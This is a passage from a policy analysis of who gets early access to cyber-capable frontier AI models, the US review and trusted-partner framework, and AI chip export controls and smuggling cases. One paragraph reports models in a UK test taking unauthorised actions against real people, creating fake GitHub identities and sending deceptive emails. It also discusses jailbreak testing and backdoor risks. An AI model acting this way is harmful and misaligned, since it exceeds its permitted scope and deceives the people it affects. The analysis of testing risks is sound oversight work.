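Such a hospital still gets partners' fixes if it installs the updates. The fixes don't help with equipment whose maker is not a partner or has gone out of business, or with flaws the hospital created by setting up its network badly, which only someone examining that network can find.

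OpenAI's offer to small operators is the larger in dollar value. On 3 September it committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training, technical support and partnerships, starting in the United States. It gives priority to water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. After attacks on American water systems, it had already offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the new commitment consists of credits, access and training rather than cash. OpenAI aims to use the full amount within six months.

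The commitment includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares warnings about threats and helps thousands of public bodies respond to attacks. Its members include utilities, public hospitals, schools and police forces. An initial group of defenders will get access to Daybreak, guided training, and direct help checking findings and organising repairs.

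The training may matter more than the model. Suppose a town's water utility has one computer technician, who uses its credits to scan the software in its pump controllers and finds 300 flaws. The technician can't rewrite the controllers' code, may not be able to shut down the pumps to install an update, and has no time to work out which flaws matter. Six months of credits would leave the utility with little more than a list of its weaknesses. MS-ISAC can give the technician someone to call, and may be able to send the same answer to many towns with the same controllers.

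Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Its new Critical Infrastructure Defense Program sends engineers to work on site with the defenders of power, water and transport systems, and gives those defenders models and threat research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, names the security firm CrowdStrike, the industrial group Hitachi and the consultancy PwC among the firms involved, and quotes a description of these systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". On-site engineers are the most promising part of either company's offer because they directly address the shortage of people, but they are also the hardest part to extend to thousands of small towns.

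*Asymmetry by Design* suggests another way to help organisations that could not safely hold a dangerous model. A government or developer would keep the model to itself, use it to run simulated attacks on other organisations' networks, and tell them what it found. A hospital, for example, would need no vetted account or AI expertise, though it would still need someone to fix the weaknesses.

### Choosing winners in the security industry

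The people who decide which defenders get access first also decide which security companies get the best tools, which has led to the complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic have become cybersecurity's kingmakers. OpenAI's rules add to this concern. Ordinary Daybreak customers may not build the models into anything they sell, and companies that want to do so have to join a separate partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including IBM, Accenture, three of the Big Four accounting firms, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco. The partners' customers don't get access to the model itself. A hospital that wants the benefit without applying for access itself therefore has to buy from a firm on OpenAI's list.

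Some firms also partner with both developers. CrowdStrike and PwC are in OpenAI's partner programme and Anthropic's infrastructure effort, and Cisco is a partner in both Glasswing and Daybreak. A start-up that neither developer picks must compete with firms that have access through both. The overlap may only reflect who the large security firms are, but the start-up is at a disadvantage even if neither developer means to favour anyone.

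There is a good case for starting with big vendors, because a firm that protects hundreds of customers can pass on what it learns to all of them, while a small consultancy helps only a few. OpenAI makes a version of this argument, saying that most organisations want better security inside the products and services they already use. But in its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI rejects limiting cyber capabilities to a few selected organisations. Anthropic has written that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and its October programme lets any qualifying security team apply.

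These replies are convincing about how many organisations have access. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and by September OpenAI had approved ten times as many. But access has widened most at the least capable tiers. Daybreak Blue is open to individuals, while GPT-6 Cyber, which offers the competitive advantage, is still limited to a group that OpenAI chooses from its Red customers.

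Critics also have little information for judging the companies. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details behind its figures. The same objection applies to how the companies choose partners. A start-up that OpenAI rejects can't tell from the company's list of factors whether it failed on security or was too small. Publishing the number of applicants each company turns down, with the reasons by category, would take the developers little effort and give attackers almost no useful information.

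## How the US government selects early recipients

Until June 2026, developers alone decided which organisations got their strongest models first. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave federal officials a role in that decision. The relevant clause gives no selection criteria, so the public has learned how the process works from journalists and the companies involved.

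### What the order provides

Under section 3(b) of the order, officials must design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the classified threshold for a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days. The government and the developer then choose trusted partners, who get the model early "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure".

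The 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, not to the public. If officials received a model on 1 March, the partners could have it by 31 March. The order doesn't limit the partners' head start, so the developer would choose when to release the model to the public. Before Trump signed the order, officials briefed companies on a longer review, with up to 90 days of government access before public release, according to The Information. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes a delay of several weeks in the order to infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the scheme should be.

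If officials think after testing that a model is too dangerous, they can tell the developer, but section 3(b) gives them no power to delay the release or demand changes. The section also doesn't set the number of partners or a procedure for settling disagreements over which ones to include. Under section 5(c), the order creates no legal rights, so a company left off the list can't use the order to sue. The closest thing to guidance on who should benefit is section 2(c), which directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help public bodies and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

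Under section 3(c), officials cannot use section 3 to require a licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The order does not ban compulsory approval altogether, because section 5(a) preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users. A developer that declines the voluntary review is still subject to those other powers.

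### What testers do with the model

The order assigns the classified benchmark to the Treasury and the security agencies. But when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came up for review in June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, tested it. OpenAI sent technical experts, who stayed in Washington to answer questions, Axios reported. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had already announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

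Testers need one version of a model to measure what it can do and another to check whether its safeguards hold. To measure hacking ability, they might give a copy of real software to a version that rarely refuses requests and see how close it gets to a working attack. They would then use jailbreaks to try to get the same help from the public version. Thirty days is enough to test single attacks, since Astra needed only about two days to break into a browser and an operating system. Testing many hardened targets would take more experts or more time.

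This kind of access creates its own risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate them in a matrix in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, based on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. Medium means the access helps considerably but is not the main route, and low means it contributes little. The table shows a selection of the ratings.

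| What the tester can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read the answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals, including its weights | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Change the weights or safety controls | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
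| See evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High | Not applicable |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the riskiest kind of access. A tester, or someone using a stolen login, could remove safety controls or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. A developer can protect its customers by letting testers change only a separate copy, but it then has another set of weights to secure. Test results also need protection, because a list of the jailbreaks that work on a model would help an attacker who has only an ordinary account.

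The matrix covers outside companies and independent researchers and expressly excludes government regulators. Most of its ratings probably still apply to federal testers, because a stolen password does the same damage whoever employs the tester. Federal testers have secure buildings and security clearances, which reduce the risk. But they may hold the secrets of several competing developers at once, which makes them a better target for foreign spies, and a developer can't easily threaten to drop the government as it could a contractor. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks as part of its job. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models, and developers have good reason to read those terms closely.

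Tests can also do harm without an intruder. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off important hacking classifiers. The two systems took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute is now building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring.

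The US government's August framework addresses some of these risks. Nolan reports that officials will keep submitted models in high-security environments and log access in detail. Hurel and colleagues recommend similar controls, along with logins that expire automatically. The framework also limits employees' access to a model under review, and Nolan interprets "employees" as the developer's own staff. If so, the limit would address a risk that is often overlooked, since companies use unreleased models internally for weeks or months. But it would burden a developer whose engineers rely on the new model, and give the company a reason to submit late or not at all.

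### Twenty customers in June

In late June, before the framework existed, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to only a small set of partners at first. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

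OpenAI's own assessment was milder. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest version, had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI placed it below the Critical level.

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 Sol with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The next day, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to The Information. OpenAI put it more softly in its public statement on 26 June, saying it had told the government which partners were taking part. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in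 restricted preview* that officials had approved each of the roughly 20 partners.

The difference matters because officials may be unable to reject a name if they only receive the list rather than approve it. The memo is probably the better evidence, since Altman was writing to the people who had to carry out the arrangement, although it also let him blame someone else for the delay. In public, he accepted extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*.

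OpenAI had reason to be cautious about refusing. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had given Anthropic roughly 90 minutes' notice of the directive that took its two best models off the market, according to Quartz (2026). But OpenAI was already working with officials on the release before then, so fear of similar treatment can't fully explain its decision. The company said a short preview was the strongest path to wide availability within weeks.

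OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). When Axios described the administration as having given the company a green light, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted". The official was formally right, because no rule obliged OpenAI to wait, but officials had asked the company to limit access, and it did so until they had finished testing.

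### Gold Eagle and the July report

Later in July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House would decide who got access to restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Next Web's summary, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the government would have to explicitly approve Anthropic's partner list for Glasswing and OpenAI's for Daybreak through a new programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official responded that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. Both accounts could be true, since the official denied that the government approves releases and CNBC's claim was about recipients.

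The executive order called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which launched as Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) describes staff receiving reports of flaws, ranking them, coordinating checks and passing on fixes. The announcement contains nothing about choosing who gets models.

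Still, a clearinghouse would have a practical reason to track and influence who gets access. If 50 companies with the same model all scan the same open-source library, its volunteer maintainers might receive 50 reports of one flaw while nobody scans the software that runs water pumps. To prevent this, Gold Eagle needs to know who has which model and what they are scanning, and it could coordinate scans better if it could add a pump manufacturer to the list of recipients. But it does not need a veto over customers to do this, and the CNBC report is the only evidence that it has one.

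### A framework that outsiders can't read

On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan reports that the companies present agreed to it, though a source said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the details. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* that it was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details.

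By September, The Information had called a place on the list perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, but organizations that wanted one, such as water utilities, had no published criteria for judging whether they qualified. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published. The White House had still not released it as of 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

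Later releases looked more like the developers' own programmes than like the June preview.

| Model | First recipients | Who chose them, according to public accounts | Wait before general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Glasswing partners and more than 40 other organisations | Anthropic | Never released generally |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | About 20 organisations | OpenAI, with government approval | 13 days |
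| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | A limited set of Daybreak organisations | OpenAI | Planned as a matter of days |
| GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November | Selected Daybreak Red customers | OpenAI | Not offered to the public |

Oddly, officials held back Sol, which OpenAI placed below the Critical level, but OpenAI planned to sell Astra, its first Critical model, to the public within days of the first customers getting it. This may be because the government tested Astra during the weeks when OpenAI was delaying it to strengthen its safeguards, or because officials had come to trust those safeguards, which kept the strongest hacking abilities from ordinary customers. The list of trusted partners is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had also approved Astra's first recipients. Officials probably didn't check every Daybreak customer as closely as the 20 in June, since OpenAI had approved about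 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September.

### Why officials might choose better, and what it costs

Intelligence agencies may know things that a developer's identity check would miss, such as that foreign hackers are already inside a regional power company or that a security start-up secretly answers to a foreign government. Officials could also insist that early recipients include rural hospitals and small utilities, which developers have served late. The order names them as intended beneficiaries, but without a public list of recipients, outsiders can't check whether they have benefited.

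The need for time to patch supports a head start for trusted partners much better than it supports the government's 30-day review. During the review, officials can use the model to protect federal systems, but power companies and software makers outside the government can't yet use it to make repairs. If rivals are six to nine months behind, as Leicht estimates, a full 30-day review uses up 11% to 17% of that lead. Because 30 days is a maximum, officials could avoid much of this loss by letting a few partners start as soon as early tests looked safe.

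Some of Trump's allies doubt that American models lead Chinese ones by enough to justify restricting access. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that two security evaluations found Chinese models level with the best American ones on cybersecurity. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access put the country's strategy at risk. If Chinese models are that close, holding back an American model mostly delays American defenders. But RUSI found that closed models keep an advantage in the hardest exploitation work, which is the work that prompted the restrictions.

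The 13-day delay probably did OpenAI little lasting harm. The unpredictability does more harm, because a company can plan for a fixed 30-day review but not for a phone call from the government in launch week. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky expected investors to value AI companies less if the government could delay their best products. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, called the government's involvement important but wanted a better balance between safety and broad access.

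Incumbents gain in several ways. The companies that attended the August meeting know rules that their smaller rivals can only guess at. The trusted partners can fix their own products first, and may also learn to build on a new model before competitors see it. Makers of open-weight models avoid the review, but some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". That worry is plausible for banks and hospitals, which have to justify their purchases to regulators.

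The most serious charge is that the scheme is not voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis published soon after the signing, warned that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become expected practice, and that companies which stay out may face informal pressure. It also warned that foreign developers' own governments might object to their giving a model to an American intelligence agency. After the GPT-5.6 release, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that government approval of public releases had become established practice. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained to Nolan of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

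The events of June and July largely support these critics. OpenAI disliked the arrangement and said so, but complied anyway. There is much less evidence for the autumn, and the Astra release gives some reason to think the pressure had eased. But public silence is weak evidence that companies had no objections, since complaining would mean criticizing officials who could still turn to export controls.

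### Published criteria, a civilian agency or a judge

The simplest remedy, which needs no new law, is to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the standards institute NIST do this in consultation with the heads of the NSA and CISA, basing the criteria on the functions that partners perform. A criterion might admit any operator of a water system above a certain size, or any maintainer of software that most banks use, if it met a security standard. A utility could then see whether it qualified and, if not, what it had to improve.

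The case for secrecy is much weaker for the selection criteria than for the classified benchmark, because an attacker would learn almost nothing useful from a rule that admits large water systems. The government could publish the criteria and still withhold the partners' names, which are more sensitive. The proposal would not give rejected companies a right of appeal or stop officials from asking a developer to delay a launch.

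Putting a different agency in charge would require Congress to act. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would place oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. One sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, told Nolan that such governance belongs "where it can be seen and questioned" rather than inside the national security apparatus. Civilian officials answer more readily to Congress and the press. But they would still depend on the NSA for knowledge of foreign hackers, and that knowledge is the best reason to involve the government in the selection.

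Anthropic favours a different limit, set out in a confidential draft bill that it had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. Under the draft, The Next Web reported, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording after criticism. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

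Under a court test, the June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have been hard to defend if Anthropic was right that weaker models on the market could do what the Amazon researchers had found. A judge would also have had to hear the company before its customers lost access, unless the law allowed emergency orders. But the government would struggle to show that a catastrophe was "imminent" until somebody had begun to misuse a model, because a model that could help someone design a virus may do no harm for a year.

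The draft's test would also not have helped the customers OpenAI turned away in June, because the government asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6 rather than ordering one, and OpenAI agreed. A law that governs only formal orders does not cover such requests, and may even encourage them, since a request is quicker than a lawsuit. Congress could require officials to put every request to delay or limit a release in writing, with reasons, and to report it to the relevant committees, in classified form where necessary.

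## Country tiers for AI chips

The Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to hold back GPT-5.6 and dropped the request two weeks later. A chip sale can't be reversed like that, so officials have to judge the buyer beforehand. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to do this for every country at once, publishing a tier for each and a numerical limit for most. The Trump administration dropped that plan in May 2025 and turned to separate deals and licences, though a rule it issued in November 2026 sorts countries again.

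### How a chip control works

If a company in Kuala Lumpur orders 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips made in Taiwan, the exporter has to find out before shipping whether American rules cover the chip, whether exporting it to Malaysia requires a licence, whether an exception applies, and who the buyer really is.

Whether the rules cover a chip depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the threshold for data-centre chips at 4,800; an H100 has a TPP of 15,832. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also covered if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could replace one powerful chip with several small ones that each fell below 4,800.

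The government adopted these measures after an earlier set failed. Its 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with each other, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a study by the think tank CSIS, manufacturers could also understate connection speeds or sell chips whose speeds customers could adjust later. Officials had underestimated how much a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China to fit within the 2023 thresholds, with a TPP of 2,368. In April 2025 the government required a licence for it anyway.

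The foreign direct product rule applies US export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software, or in plants that depend on them. It covers practically every advanced chip, including those made in Taiwan.

BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. The group under US arms embargoes, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, gets the strictest treatment. Where an export needs a licence, the rules also set whether officials review the application with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. Exporters can ship without a licence if they meet the conditions of an exception. For example, they can send some high-end chips that aren't meant for data centres to China after giving BIS 25 days' notice.

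Finally, the exporter has to check who owns the buyer. If a company in Kuala Lumpur has a parent in Beijing, the rules treat it as Chinese. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from 31 May 2026 confirming that this rule, which dates from November 2023, still applied. BIS also keeps a list of companies that exporters need a licence to supply. In 2025 it extended those controls to the listed companies' affiliates, which would have stopped a listed firm from buying through a subsidiary. In November 2025 it suspended the extension for a year, on terms given in BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

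### Caps for the middle of the world

The diffusion rule of January 2025 required a licence to send advanced data-centre chips anywhere, and set out who could have them and on what terms. The table converts the rule's limits into H100s by dividing them by 15,832.

| Recipient | What the rule allowed | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Companies based in 18 allied countries | Chips without a licence, after the buyer signed a certificate | No fixed limit |
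| Each country in the middle group | Licences with a presumption of approval up to 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, then denial | About 49,900 |
| A middle-group country whose government gave the US assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | About 99,800 |
| A single buyer outside the embargoed group | 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence | About 1,700 |
| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Licences with a presumption of denial | In effect none |

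The allies were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. The middle group was all other countries not under embargo, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states.

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* gives the country cap as 50,000 chips, which is right for H100s. But the rule measured the cap in total processing performance (TPP), so faster chips used it up sooner. A country buying chips four times as powerful as the H100 would reach its cap with about 12,500 of them. The cap covered the whole period, so a country that used it all in 2025 would get no more chips in 2026.

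The exception for small buyers was meant for customers such as universities, which might need a few hundred chips. BIS counted purchases per ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not increase its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. Buyers had to sign a certificate, and sellers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

BIS counted only licensed chips towards a country's cap, so chips sold under the exception came on top of it. Thirty unrelated companies in one country could have bought about 51,000 H100s a year without a licence, slightly more than the cap allowed the country in three years. This made the exception the obvious route for smugglers, since one customer may be behind thirty companies that look unrelated.

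### Larger allowances for supervised buyers

Companies that wanted more chips than the caps allowed could apply for one of two kinds of validated end user status, which meant accepting American supervision of their data centres.

A company based in the United States or an allied country could apply for universal status, which let it build in most of the world with one approval. It could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put up to 250,000 in the middle group, but at most 70,000 in Malaysia.

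A company from a middle-group country could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time and had a separate chip allowance that rose over time.

| Date | Allowance per company and country (TPP) | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 633 million | About 40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1.58 billion | About 100,000 |
| End of 2026 | 4.27 billion | About 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5.06 billion | About 320,000 |

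These allowances did not count towards the country's cap. If BIS had approved three national companies in India, they could together have owned some 960,000 H100s there by 2027, about 19 times the cap. National status also required an agreement between the two governments. The rule set much looser limits for buyers who would accept supervision than for those who would not.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's text required an approved data centre to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company had to vet its staff, remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, keep a record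 of who held the chips during delivery, and report its inventory twice a year. National companies also had to list their customers.

They also had to show that they could check whether their chips were still in the country. The rule suggested measuring how long a chip took to answer a message from a secure server nearby. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can't make a distant chip answer faster than light allows, but a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has left, because a busy network also causes delays.

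### Why the rule never took effect

BIS (2025) gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and a year to meet the main security conditions. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The industry and partner governments had raised similar objections.

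Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that BIS promised to formally rescind the diffusion rule and replace it. The rescission took another 18 months. Until then the rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, and companies could not be sure which parts merely restated older requirements that still applied. The May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies settled one of these questions a year late.

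### Deals, licences and a partial return to tiers

The administration turned first to negotiation. Within days of dropping the rule, President Trump visited the Gulf and announced large AI projects there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of tens of thousands of Nvidia's newest chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, both of which have close ties to their governments. The terms applied only to those buyers, so a company in Kazakhstan or Kenya could learn little from them about its own chances of approval.

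In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but better memory, and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

An exporter that wants a licence has to certify, among other things, that:

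- sales to China won't delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will run KYC checks on remote users;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from each shipment.

The exporter must also list remote users who are in, or whose parent companies are in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

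The laboratory test also gives the government a share of each sale to China. Taiwanese factories make most of these chips, so testing them in the United States means importing them first. The day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips, exempting those that American data centres will use.

The volume limit is loose. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000, which together have ten times the TPP that the diffusion rule allowed a middle-group country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) objects that the policy gives China high-end chips it would otherwise lack, helps it develop better frontier models, and sets conditions that are hard to audit and enforce. The testing requirement does little to make auditing or enforcement easier, because a laboratory can confirm that a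 chip is an H200 but not who will be using it a year later.

The administration had not yet replaced the diffusion rule's global scheme. The Commerce Department drafted a new rule but withdrew it in March 2026 without publishing it. In November it issued BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinded the diffusion rule and changed where exporters need licences. Morrison Foerster explains that the new rule restored the older requirements for countries of security concern, which include China and much of the Middle East and Central Asia. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. The rule's limits on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies are covered earlier, with customer checks.

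The next table compares the two schemes for the same H200, assuming the buyer doesn't rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

| Buyer | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French company in France | No licence, but a certificate | No licence |
| Polish company in Poland | Country cap, small-buyer exception or national status | No licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Country cap, small-buyer exception or national status | Licence |
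| American company in Malaysia | Universal status, with at most 7% of its computing power there | No licence, but reports to BIS |
| Chinese company in Malaysia | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese company in China | Presumption of denial | Case-by-case review |

Poland gained most from the change. Malaysian companies are formally worse off because every purchase now needs a licence, although the requirement alone doesn't show how often officials will refuse. American cloud companies in Malaysia now have an advantage over local ones and no longer face the diffusion rule's 7% limit.

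The treatment of Chinese companies looks backwards, because a company in Beijing can apply for H200s with some hope of approval while its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur faces a presumption of denial. Chips sold directly to China pass through the United States, where the government can test them and collect its tariff, and officials know where they are going. None of this applies to an order from Kuala Lumpur. Even so, the rule would leave the subsidiary worse off if it was completely open about who owned it.

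John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that the most advanced American chips are "simply not for sale" to China. His statement is accurate only because the H200, which is for sale to China, no longer counts as one of the most advanced chips.

### How chips get to China anyway

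Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000, nearly three times the diffusion rule's cap for a country. That range is too wide to tell whether enforcement is getting better or worse.

Court cases reveal more about how chips are smuggled than about how many are. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. People involved in the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, over servers that went to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors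 allege that the defendants set up dummy servers to show inspectors.

Taiwan brought its own case in August, when prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in connection with 130 Nvidia B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure". Some of the other defendants worked for Super Micro. The case was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports.

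On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment in the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that investigators had suspected of diverting chips. The defendant is Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao worked on Megaspeed's behalf and conspired with other businessmen to send servers with Nvidia chips to China (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). The Commerce Department had opened its investigation about two years earlier.

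The chips in these two cases add up to less than 5% of CNAS's middle estimate for one year of the trade, although the schemes ran at different times. A B300 server normally holds eight chips, so the Taiwanese case involves about 1,040. At $30,000 a chip, the Houston scheme involved about 5,300.

The cases also cast doubt on whether country tiers can stop smuggling. Houston is in the United States, and Taiwan was one of the diffusion rule's 18 allies, so neither group of smugglers would have run into a country cap. A cap could have limited how many chips went through Singapore or Malaysia, but smugglers could have shifted some of their buying to top-tier countries, where the rules treated buyers as safe.

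Any tier system requires checks on where the chips are after delivery. According to the same CNAS study, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia in mid-2025. An officer who inspected two sites a week would cover about 100 a year, and a smuggler would need to have servers, or convincing dummies, in place only on the day of the visit. More officers would help, but automatic location checks like the one in the diffusion rule would probably help more, because they can run every day and a dummy server can't respond to them.

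Enforcement has also become a political problem. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records on whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal, which also involves Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, although Commerce issued it.

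### Predictable tiers or negotiated access

Data centres take years to plan and build. Under the diffusion rule, a company in Warsaw could have looked up how many chips it would be allowed to own at the end of 2026 and what it would have to do to get them. The US government has since dropped the rule, withdrawn a draft replacement and issued a new regime, all within 18 months. The Warsaw company came out ahead, unlike companies in Kuala Lumpur, but it couldn't have planned on that.

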